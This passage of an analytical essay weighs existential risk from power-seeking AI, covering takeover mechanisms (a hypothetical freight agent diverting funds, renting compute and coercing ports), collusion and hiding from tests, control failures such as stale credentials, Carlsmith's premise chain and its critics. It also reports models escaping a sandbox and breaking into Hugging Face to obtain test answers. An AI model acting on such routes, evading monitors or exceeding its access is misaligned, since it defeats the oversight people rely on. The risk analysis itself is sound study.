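This rule suits a table used to choose defences, because it lists each act next to the people who could have stopped it. A regulator who wants to know how much money AI systems control would do better to group acts by what the AI gained. Either rule works if the analyst applies it to every row.

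### What each mechanism needs

In the freight case, each step depended on earlier ones:

- Access: the company had already given the agent access to its funds, so the agent needed no other mechanism.
- Money: to divert the funds, the agent needed that access and a company that didn't check its accounts closely.
- Compute: to rent computers, it needed the money and a rental firm that didn't ask who its customer was.
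- Infrastructure: to run scheduling for ports and power companies, the copies needed computers, willing customers, and dockers and engineers to do the physical work.
- Coercion: to get their way by threatening food and electricity supplies, the copies needed control of the scheduling. They also needed the ports to have lost the staff who could replace them.

Some of these needs have substitutes. If the rental firm had refused, the agent might have hacked into other computers, so a better customer check could have changed how the agent got computers without stopping it. But the copies had no substitute for the ports' dependence on them. An analyst should therefore note whether anything else on the list could meet each need, because a defence is most valuable when it blocks a need that has no substitute.

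Working backwards through what each step needs also shows where a route can start. An AI can get computers by buying or hacking them, but it needs computers to earn money or to hack. An AI with neither money nor access to computers therefore can't start unless somebody gives it one of them. People routinely do, because agents need accounts, permissions and computing power to do their jobs.

Rating mechanisms separately can mislead an analyst who ignores the links between them. An AI might be unable to open a bank account by itself but find it easy with a human accomplice, so rating money alone would understate the danger. Rating coercion as though the AI already controlled the ports would overstate it, because that ignores how hard it is to gain control of them. Because the mechanisms are linked, multiplying their separate probabilities would also give the wrong combined probability.

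### Secrecy and coordination

Secrecy and coordination strengthen other mechanisms, so if either fails, many of them can fail too. If an auditor had noticed the missing money early, the company could have traced the payments, the rental firm could have closed the account, and somebody could have warned the ports. The agent would have lost its money, computers and customers at about the same time. But an AI that hides well weakens every defence that relies on somebody noticing it, so three such defences may offer little more protection than one.

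Secrecy can also distort the evidence behind the ratings. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms copied themselves. His program tested each mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. With no intention of deceiving anyone, the organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it, so they survived to replicate outside it. If an AI model hid its abilities in tests, whether deliberately or not, many of its capability ratings would be too low at once.

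Coordination between AI systems could defeat several safeguards together. A Cooperative AI Foundation report, quoted by 80,000 Hours, points out that many approaches to safety rely on AI systems not cooperating. In one such approach, two systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge the answer. If the systems secretly worked together, the human would learn much less from the argument.

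An AI takeover could depend more or less on these multipliers, depending on which systems carry it out. 80,000 Hours describes three forms: a takeover by one superintelligent system, by an army of copies of a roughly human-level system, or by different systems that decide to unite against humanity. The comparison below is an inference from those descriptions.

| Form | Coordination | Secrecy | A likely weakness |
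|---|---|---|---|
| One superintelligent system | It hardly needs any | It must hide until it is strong enough to act openly | Developers may catch it before it gets far ahead |
| Many copies | Shared goals make it easier | Every copy must avoid giving the plan away | Evidence about one copy is evidence about all of them |
| Colluding systems | They must find one another and agree on how to share power | Any member could reveal the plan | One system may betray the others |

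Fixing one company's model could stop many copies of that model from acting together, but it would leave most of a group of colluding models from different companies unchanged. An analyst should therefore say which of these two cases a rating covers. Evidence that copies of one model cooperate does not show that rival companies' models would.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Every entry on Carlsmith's list is something an AI could use to gain power, so a list like this can easily miss a catastrophe in which people lose influence without any AI trying to take it.

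Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that even steady progress in AI, with no coordinated power-seeking, could permanently disempower humanity. People shape society through deliberate choices such as voting, but also because economies, cultures and states can't function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI could weaken it in each of the three systems:

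- The economy: about 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Most people can buy things because somebody will pay for their work. If AI did that work, people would have less to spend and companies would have less reason to make what they want.
- Culture: a movement that destroyed its followers has usually died out with them. AI systems could keep spreading an ideology however much it harmed people.
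- States: governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state that lived on taxes from AI businesses and used AI police might need its citizens even less.

Competition would make gradual disempowerment hard to stop. In an example from 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price plummets, because the AI systems had a far better strategy. A remedy in one social system can also create a problem in another. If the government supported everyone who had lost their job, people would depend on a state that no longer relied on their taxes.

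The process might begin before AI replaces many workers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, expects people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams were more efficient but their work reflected human values less well, they could still win, and important work would drift away from what people value.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a distinction by Bales that helps reveal this kind of gap. AI systems might dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in determining humanity's future. Carlsmith's mechanisms mostly concern domination, so an analyst who checked them against all three categories would find little about incapacitation or disenfranchisement.

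### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Tom Davidson makes the main criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that unless AI is misaligned, a few people will probably gain enormous power, rather than everyone losing it. Wages might disappear, but people would still own companies and other assets, and AI could invest the income for them. Their money would also give them a strong influence on what culture AI produced.

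Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of the main countries and AI companies would lose power, because there are only a few dozen of them and they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that a scenario where everyone loses power even though the technical problem of alignment has been solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also expects people to have time to respond, because the process is gradual.

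One reply is that people can own something on paper without controlling it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in how it taxes people or what happens to the money. Owners also rely on the state to protect their property. Today, people who lose their savings can often go back to work, but they couldn't if nobody needed workers.

The example of the king is weaker than it looks, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war, an execution and a revolution, which is closer to a violent takeover than to a gradual loss of influence. The point about property is stronger. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers laws that still protect people after they have lost all their bargaining power. Something has to enforce those laws. It could be another AI, in which case people depend on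 how much that AI cares about them, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what "aligned" means. An AI might faithfully serve a ministry or a company without serving the people who are supposed to run it. Davidson accepts that the argument is most useful if people solve the technical problem but choose not to make AI truthful or loyal to human interests. His criticism is a good reason to doubt that everyone would lose power, but it doesn't show that most people would keep theirs.

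Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who expected to lose their jobs or their vote might organise, protest or force governments to act. Kulveit and colleagues do consider protest, but they argue that AI surveillance and policing could make it ineffective. That argument would apply less to the early years, before states had such systems. Jedlička also thinks resistance could lead to major social conflict, so it might not make the transition safe.

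Gradual disempowerment deserves a row in the table, but the "Would it?" column doesn't apply as written, because it can happen without any AI wanting power. For this row, the column should cover whether companies, governments and users would keep handing over decisions. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may still be able to replace the AI or change the arrangement. Gradual disempowerment also affects the other rows, because a power-seeking system has less need for weapons to coerce a society that can't function without AI.

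### Finding gaps with hazard analysis

Analysts can look for missing entries systematically by borrowing a method from industries such as aviation. Older methods, such as fault trees, trace an accident back to a broken part. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can also find accidents in which every part works as designed. It rests on an accident model called STAMP, which treats safety as a problem of control. STPA has four steps, which the freight case can illustrate:

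1. Decide which losses to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. The company might want to avoid losing money, and a dangerous condition would be an agent that can make payments without independent checks.
2. Map who controls what, and how they learn whether it is working. Managers control the agent, the agent controls the schedule, and managers learn about delays from records that the agent can alter.
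3. List the ways each control action could be unsafe. Managers might fail to shut down the agent when they should, approve a payment they should refuse, order retraining too late, or stop an audit too soon.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. Managers might order retraining too late because the records showed no delays.

The method is useful here because it starts from how people could lose control, while Carlsmith starts from what the AI could gain. Altered records would have no separate row on his list, although they might come up under secrecy. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), a team can apply the method early enough to influence a system's design, or to a system already in use.

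Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues turned the method into prompts about AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The prompts cover each part of a control loop: the controller, the process it controls, the sensors that report back, and the mechanisms that carry out commands. They also cover delays in the loop. Barrett and colleagues tried the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages.

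The study covered only a simple control loop in normal operation. It did not fully address groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves, or systems with no single controller, and it left open whether the method would work for AI as capable as humans. These gaps matter for existential risk because colluding systems and self-improvement are among the most worrying possibilities. Gradual disempowerment is also relevant, since it could happen because no single controller runs an economy or a culture.

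### From 250 scenarios to about 30

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined a more realistic case, a coding agent working inside a leading AI company. They used public documents to model a generic company and assumed the company already had monitoring, code review and restrictions on what the agent could do. Their control map had a safety team, a software engineer and the agent, which writes code and runs commands.

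They used an AI model to generate about 250 scenarios in which control fails, then checked them. These were too detailed to work with, so they had another copy of the model group them into about 30 general types. The final list has 35. Some examples are:

- The safety team spots a problem but needs so many approvals that its order to stop the agent comes too late.
- An engineer removes the agent's permission to use a system, but a stored credential still lets it in.
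- Reviewers trust the agent because its past work was good, so they stop checking carefully.
- The shutdown command works only if the program cooperates, and the program has stopped responding.

Only some of these failures require the AI to resist. The others would still help a power-seeking AI, so they belong in the analyst's assessment of whether circumstances would let it succeed.

Carlucci and colleagues also looked for dangers in published policies and everyday work. In the policies, they found a named role with authority to deploy a model internally before a full audit, but no named role with authority to pause or restrict its use. Companies may have such a role without naming it in public documents.

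Their analysis of everyday work found that defenders have a counterpart to the AI's multipliers, because the same policies shape how engineers use the agent, what it may do, how reviewers check its code and how monitors watch it. If staff keep granting small exceptions under pressure to work faster, all four safeguards can weaken together. A table that treated them as independent would overstate the company's protection.

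The method can't show how likely any of these failures is. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank them, because that would take data on real incidents and workloads that companies don't publish, and they did not confirm that the failures happen in practice. Other analysts might draw the control map differently and find other scenarios, and using AI to generate and group the scenarios may have affected which ones appeared. The analysis of everyday work also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it could miss an AI that deliberately adapted to avoid its monitors.

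The boundary of the analysis also affects what the list leaves out. Carlucci and colleagues drew it around the company, so their study mostly excludes harm to society as a whole. A company could fix all 35 types of failure and still sell products that contribute to gradual disempowerment.

### Leaving room for unknown mechanisms

No method can guarantee a complete list. 80,000 Hours expects that a huge workforce of AI copies might come up with many options that people haven't considered. An analyst can allow for this by adding a catch-all row for unknown mechanisms. Known mechanisms that are awkward to classify, such as gradual disempowerment, should not go in that row.

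It is difficult to say how much of the risk belongs in the catch-all. The number of known mechanisms is little help, because it depends on how finely the analyst divides them. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, grouped 250 scenarios into 35 types without discovering or ruling out any. Surveyed researchers have put much of their probability on scenarios outside the best-known ones, but that is also a judgement.

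The method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen can also estimate how many mechanisms are missing, though it can't settle the matter. Suppose two analysts work separately. One lists 20 mechanisms and the other lists 15, with 10 on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first analyst's mechanisms, so perhaps the second list's 15 are half of all mechanisms, which would make 30 in total. The two analysts have found 25 between them, so about five would be missing.

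The calculation assumes that the analysts found their mechanisms independently. If they had read the same papers, their lists might have 12 mechanisms in common. The estimated total would then fall to 25, of which they have found 23, so only two would seem to be missing. Shared reading would thus make the number of missing mechanisms look smaller than it is. Even a correct count of the missing mechanisms would not give the probability that they cause catastrophe, since one of them could be more dangerous than everything on the list.

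An analyst therefore has to choose a figure for the catch-all and explain the choice. A larger figure makes sense if new reviews keep finding mechanisms that fit nowhere on the list, or if the AI is far more capable than the people who wrote it. A smaller figure makes sense if independent teams with different backgrounds keep finding the same mechanisms.

Defenders can't design a specific safeguard against a mechanism nobody has thought of, but they can prepare to limit the damage and recover. Manual controls, spare supplies and people who can work without AI would help after many kinds of attack. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. If so, an unknown mechanism that got past prevention could also disable recovery.

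## Estimating the total risk from a chain of premises

An analyst can estimate the probability of catastrophe by dividing the whole story into steps, estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the results. Carlsmith did this in 2021 with six premises and estimated a probability of about 5% by 2070. Ratings of separate mechanisms don't give such a probability, even when combined.

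### The six premises

The method uses the chain rule of probability:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
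| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for premise 1 is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he encourages readers to substitute theirs. He has some doubt about premise 2 because collections of specialised systems might do most of the work without planning or strategic awareness.

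He found premise 3 harder to judge. Training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary tests should expose many faulty systems unless the systems hide their faults. But companies might misjudge a very profitable system, or knowingly take a risk because their competitors do.

If premises 2 and 3 are true, people are probably building tempting systems that would seek power, so Carlsmith gives premise 4 a fairly high 65%. He gives premise 5 only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is still very far from the disempowerment of humanity, though a world that had allowed that much damage would already be in serious trouble.

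In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate premises in the note announcing the change. He had never treated the 5% as stable. When he entered low and high estimates for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

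Small changes to the premises' probabilities have a large effect on the total because the total is their product. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises the total from 5.1% to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8%.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

Carlsmith asked other researchers to review the argument and give their own numbers. 80,000 Hours reports that their totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The reviewers included the philosophers Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad and the AI researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo. A group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, reviewed it later. The table shows their probabilities for each premise, in per cent.

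| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Superforecasters (median, 2023) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

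The reviewers Aschenbrenner and Thorstad reached low totals for quite different reasons. Aschenbrenner expected powerful AI to arrive later and thought an AI-run future might not be so bad. Thorstad's total is tiny almost entirely because of low probabilities for premises 3 and 5. With Carlsmith's numbers for those two, it would be 0.7%.

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. They thought it more likely that people would build these systems and that making them safe would be hard. But they gave premise 5 only 5%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%, so much of their disagreement is about whether AI systems could turn a disaster into permanent control.

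### Where mechanisms enter

Mechanisms matter most for premise 5, because it concerns whether power-seeking AI systems can get enough power and keep it. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes conjunctive models, in which a catastrophe happens only if several conditions all hold, from disjunctive models, in which any one condition is enough. A catastrophe is therefore at most as probable as its least likely condition in a conjunctive model, and at least as probable as its most likely condition in a disjunctive one. Carlsmith's chain is conjunctive, but premise 5 contains a disjunctive model, because humanity could lose its power in several ways.

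Suppose an analyst sorts these routes into four groups. Assuming premises 1 to 4 are true, she gives a 15% probability to routes through economic dependence, and 10% each to routes through political control, cyberattacks and weapons. The probability of premise 5 depends on how the groups overlap:

| How the groups are related | Formula | Premise 5 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 − (1 − 0.15)(1 − 0.10)³ | 38% | 4.9% |
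| The smaller ones occur only alongside the largest | the largest probability, 0.15 | 15% | 1.9% |
| Mutually exclusive | 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 | 45% | 5.8% |

The last column multiplies premise 5 by Carlsmith's other five numbers, whose product is 12.8%. For any set of groups with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the general rule is:

largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ the smaller of 1 and p₁ + p₂ + …

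So the same four judgements give totals that differ by a factor of three. None of the three cases is very realistic, because the mechanisms behind the routes depend on one another. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems can hide their plans well. If they can, each group is twice as probable as before (30%, 20%, 20% and 20%). If they can't, every group fails. Each group's overall probability is unchanged, but premise 5 becomes

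0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.30)(1 − 0.20)³] = 32%

and the total risk is 4.1%.

The overlap also determines how much a defence reduces the risk. If governments made the weapons routes impossible, the probability of premise 5 would fall from 38% to 31% in the independent case and from 45% to 35% in the mutually exclusive case. It would not change if the weapons routes only ever occurred alongside economic dependence, because that dependence would still be enough to make the premise true.

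An analyst can't derive these percentages from the ratings in the mechanism tables. Premise 5 covers everything up to 2070, includes cases where AI systems combine mechanisms, and assumes that they have already caused a trillion dollars of damage. At least some of their methods would then have worked on a large scale, so an analyst who rated every mechanism "weak" today could still reasonably give premise 5 a high probability.

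Mechanisms also have some effect on the probability of premise 4, since a system needs some means of causing a trillion dollars of damage. Better cyber defences, for example, might lower the probabilities of both premise 4 and premise 5. The analyst should reconsider the estimate for premise 5 after changing the one for premise 4, because the systems that could still cause that much damage would be the ones that good defences had failed to stop.

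### Updating the chain in 2026

As of December 2026, there is a good case that premise 1 is met. AI agents make and carry out plans, and the best ones are probably good enough at hacking and research to meet Carlsmith's modest capability threshold. Strategic awareness is the least certain of his three properties, because outsiders can't easily tell how well a model understands what power would let it do. Premise 2 is easier to settle, since companies already compete to build and sell agents.

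If premise 1 is certain, its 65% becomes 100%:

1 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 7.9%

If premise 2 is also certain, the total is 9.9%. This is close to Carlsmith's revised estimate only by coincidence, since he made the revision in 2022.

The 9.9% combines new facts about the first two premises with opinions from 2021 about the other four, so it is not a proper estimate for 2026. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 covered many possible futures, including some in which powerful AI arrived in the 2060s and worked nothing like a language model. That number needs revising now that people know more about when such systems arrived and how they work.

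80,000 Hours thinks shorter timelines probably raise the risk because they leave less time to learn how to make AI safe. Early arrival also leaves more years before 2070 in which something could go wrong.

The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which researchers told Anthropic's Mythos Preview to escape its restricted environment and email one of them. The model did so, then posted details of its escape on several public websites without being asked. This is evidence that developers can't reliably predict what their systems will do. But the model was following an instruction when it escaped, and there is still no substantial evidence of lasting, open-ended goals.

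Premise 4 depends partly on how people respond to early failures, which Carlsmith calls warning shots. In 2021 he expected a good number of these before any truly severe failure. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like one, so analysts can now observe the response rather than guess.

Carlsmith gives several reasons not to rely on warning shots. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies they can't detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would notice, so there may be fewer visible failures even if the underlying problem remains. Some companies may also carry on despite the warnings, just as climate change is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

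Some precedents are more hopeful. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer nuclear power stations, and people have largely avoided cloning humans although it might be possible. A frightening AI failure could lead to product recalls, new laws or bans. But these responses take time, and faster AI research would leave less of it, which is a reason to raise the probability of premise 5. If defenders also had better AI, that would be a reason to lower it.

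The total is very sensitive to these judgements. If premises 1 and 2 are treated as met, halving premise 3 to 20% brings the total back to 4.9%, while raising premises 3 and 5 to 60% each brings it to 22%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, which made his overall chance no more than 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. His chance of passing the other two was at most 25% by Silver's numbers, but 75% according to prediction markets.

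*Multiple stage fallacy* uses this example to explain how a long list of stages can make almost anything look improbable. Silver's low starting estimate may have been reasonable, but he probably set the later ones too low, because a candidate who had already won that much was evidently stronger than he had assumed. People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities such as 95%, so every extra stage pushes the answer down. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method.

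In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares applies this criticism to the six premises. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each premise about 50%, which results in a total near 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, so Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the method. Soares's own probabilities for a three-premise version are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

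Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by writing a three-premise version. He gave a 65% probability that it would be possible to build such systems, 35% that making them safe would be difficult, and 20% that they would cause an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. This is a weak check, because he already knew the result from his six-premise version.

Carlsmith's better reply is that some claims do require many things to happen. To estimate the chance that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply several small probabilities. An analyst has to find the steps that the argument needs without inventing others. Carlsmith thinks that even the simplest version of the argument has at least two steps: somebody builds the AI, and people fail to survive it.

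Soares also objects that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as something that needs six things to go wrong. He suggests instead asking what must go right for humanity to survive. Survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who work on it seriously and competently. A cautious person might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

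But this version has the same weakness in the opposite direction. Carlsmith points out that people might survive without all three, for example if they had only ten years but the problem turned out to be easy. Working through both versions is still useful, because if the two answers conflict, at least some of the analyst's numbers are wrong.

Another check is to estimate the total directly and compare it with the product. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave as a total. These gaps suggest that the product is often lower than what people believe. They don't prove that the fallacy is at work, because the product of the medians need not equal the median total, and some people may have included scenarios outside the chain.

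### Premises that are true or false together

The chain rule accounts for dependence between premises only if people estimate the probability of each premise as if the earlier ones were true. This is hard to do, and forgetting to do it usually makes the estimate of total risk too low.

Suppose governments and companies are equally likely to be good or bad at handling dangerous AI. If they are good at it, premise 4 has a probability of 40% and premise 5 has 15%. If they are bad at it, the figures are 90% and 65%. The simple averages are 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's numbers, and they multiply to 26%. But the correct probability that both premises are true is

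(0.5 × 0.40 × 0.15) + (0.5 × 0.90 × 0.65) = 32%

After a trillion-dollar disaster, the probability of premise 5 should rise from 40% to about 50%, because such a disaster is a sign that governments and companies are bad at handling AI. This raises the total risk to 6.4%.

Soares argues that the real connection is much stronger. He thinks few systems could cause a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, so the world might never get a warning on that scale. He also doubts that a warning would help. Covid-19 cost about $10 trillion, and he did not expect governments to respond by banning even the riskiest experiments on viruses.

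Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling and said he was considering a higher number for premise 5. He still expected a vivid enough disaster to change behaviour. If an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, he could imagine bans on research and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that this might work, but thought it very unlikely that an AI failure would be that large and not even larger.

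Not all factors are connected in this way. Carlsmith, for example, sees no obvious reason why the technical difficulty of alignment should be related to how well governments respond. An analyst who suspects a common cause can estimate the chain separately for each case, as in the example above, and average the results.

### Catastrophes outside the chain

AI could also cause an existential catastrophe even if some of the six premises are false. Carlsmith gives some examples that still involve power-seeking. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. A company might accidentally release a system that nobody thought attractive to deploy. A system that lacked one of his three properties might seek power. He therefore calls his estimate a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

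He thinks few routes to catastrophe bypass the premises, since nearly every story of power-seeking AI causing an existential catastrophe includes enormous damage and the loss of human control. This seems right for the last three premises, which nearly describe the catastrophe itself. It is less clear for premise 3, because people could fail to make systems safe even if doing so were easy.

The estimate by definition excludes many other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power, or gradual disempowerment in which no AI seeks power. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that a narrow definition can make a risk look smaller by moving part of it into another category. A reader could mistake the 5% for the total danger from AI. The commenter suggested giving a broader estimate alongside the narrow one, which would solve the problem with little extra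 work.

### False precision

Each number in the chain behind a figure such as 5.1% is somebody's opinion, although the result looks like a measurement. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), says anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", and his own guess is 10% to 20%.

Carlsmith largely accepts this. He doubts that his premises are precise enough for a real forecast, and he notes that most people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. He gives numbers because a phrase like "significant risk" can hide a disagreement. Two people who both accept that phrase might mean 1% and 50%, and they couldn't tell from it that they disagree about premise 3.

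In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates makes the more technical objection that a single average is misleading if the probability of each premise could plausibly be very high or very low. Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, and finds that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

An average risk estimate can mislead. Suppose there is a 90% chance that we live in a world where the risk is 1%, and a 10% chance that we live in one where it is 41%. The average is 5%, although neither world has a risk of 5%. The difference between the two worlds matters to a researcher, because finding out which one is real would be very valuable. But somebody who has to decide today how much to spend on prevention should use 5%, because that is the probability of catastrophe given what they know. Reporting the range as well as the average is useful to both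 of them.

### Would AI systems really seek that much power?

Premises 3 and 4 both rely on instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal realisation: power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Goal pursuit: many intelligent agents would be likely to seek power.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

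Carlsmith's argument needs the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI with several goals might similarly find power useful but not think it worth disempowering humanity to get it.

The mathematical theorems don't close this gap. The theorem by Turner and colleagues is about keeping options open, for example by avoiding shutdown, which is far less than taking over the world. It also doesn't account for developers' influence on a system's goals. Thorstad adds that the agents in such models are strangely both "wise" and "foolish", because they are clever enough to defeat humanity but have no way to understand why they shouldn't.

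Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops the criticism with a thought experiment in which developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the real world, so by the logic of the theorem, most agents would go there. If they would, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if a clever agent would see that Dreamland is not much different from being switched off, counting options is a poor way to predict what it will do.

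The theorem's "most" is also less alarming than it sounds. It means most of the ways of swapping an agent's rewards between outcomes. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one, because his upbringing and his ability to learn shaped his values. Training also shapes an AI's values, though imperfectly.

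He also considers a less formal argument, that developers will deploy misaligned systems and that these will seek power. He accepts that some misalignment is likely, but argues that a system would have to be drastically misaligned to be willing to disempower humanity for the sake of its goals. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

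That test shows that a model can recognise a terrible plan, but it is weak evidence about how an agent would behave. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so even though they could presumably have explained why breaking into companies is wrong. However, they were trying to get the answers to a test, which is very different from trying to rule the world. The incident therefore weakens Thorstad's reassurance but does not establish the strong claim he doubts.

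### The best reply

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) answers Thorstad's earlier paper and similar work by Dmitri Gallow. Tarsney models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome, always picking the branch with the highest expected value. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he assigns values to the outcomes at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. He proves that such an agent tends to seek power, on several definitions of the term. This result is more general than Turner's because it doesn't require the agent to collect rewards at every step.

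Tarsney also proves that no definition of this kind can rank every pair of options. For example, an agent might have to choose between a laboratory, which makes outcomes 1 and 2 available, and a newspaper, which makes outcomes 3 and 4 available. Nobody can say which option gives the agent more power without knowing what it wants, so instrumental convergence doesn't help to predict its choice.

If a third option makes all ten outcomes available, the agent can do at least as well with it as with either of the others, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney therefore argues that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This is worrying, because those are the agents that could disempower humanity.

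The reply restores part of the argument. But the third option in the example has no downside, unlike a real takeover, and Tarsney's proof also leaves out the developers' influence. He acknowledges that he defends only one step of the argument that AI could cause catastrophe, and he is unsure whether alignment will be hard.

His conclusion is another reason to think that the mechanisms available to an AI affect its motives. The argument that an AI would try to take over is stronger if some combination of mechanisms offers a realistic path to overwhelming power.

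### Which premises the objection lowers

Thorstad's argument is a reason to lower the probability of premise 3, because useful systems that don't seek dangerous amounts of power may be easier to build than Carlsmith supposed. It is also a reason to lower the probability of premise 4, since deployed systems might seek power only in small ways. It has less effect on premise 5, which is mostly about whether people can stop systems that are already seeking power on a large scale. It could still lower premise 5 somewhat, because an AI with some scruples might stop short of taking complete control.

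This objection should mostly lower the probability of premise 3. Premise 4 assumes that premise 3 is true, so it already assumes that people find it hard to build attractive systems that don't seek power, and lowering its probability for the same reason would count the objection twice. If premises 1 and 2 are met, halving the probability of premise 3 lowers the total risk from 9.9% to 4.9%. Halving the probability of premise 4 as well lowers the total to 2.5%, but this is justified only with a separate reason to expect that power-seeking systems would do limited damage.

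The objection can't justify the 0.1% that Thorstad gave premise 3 in his review. As Tarsney notes, Thorstad and Gallow mainly show that existing arguments fail to support the claim, not that the claim is false. A reader who relied on the theorems should become less confident in the claim, but would need positive evidence that training reliably prevents dangerous power-seeking before treating the risk as negligible.

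## Estimating the total risk scenario by scenario and by survey

Carlsmith splits one scenario into steps and multiplies their probabilities. The other common method splits the risk into different scenarios and adds their probabilities. An analyst might give 3% to AI systems taking over, 2% to people deliberately misusing AI, 1% to a war that AI made worse and 1% to everything else, for a total of 7%. She could also start with the 7% total and divide it among the scenarios.

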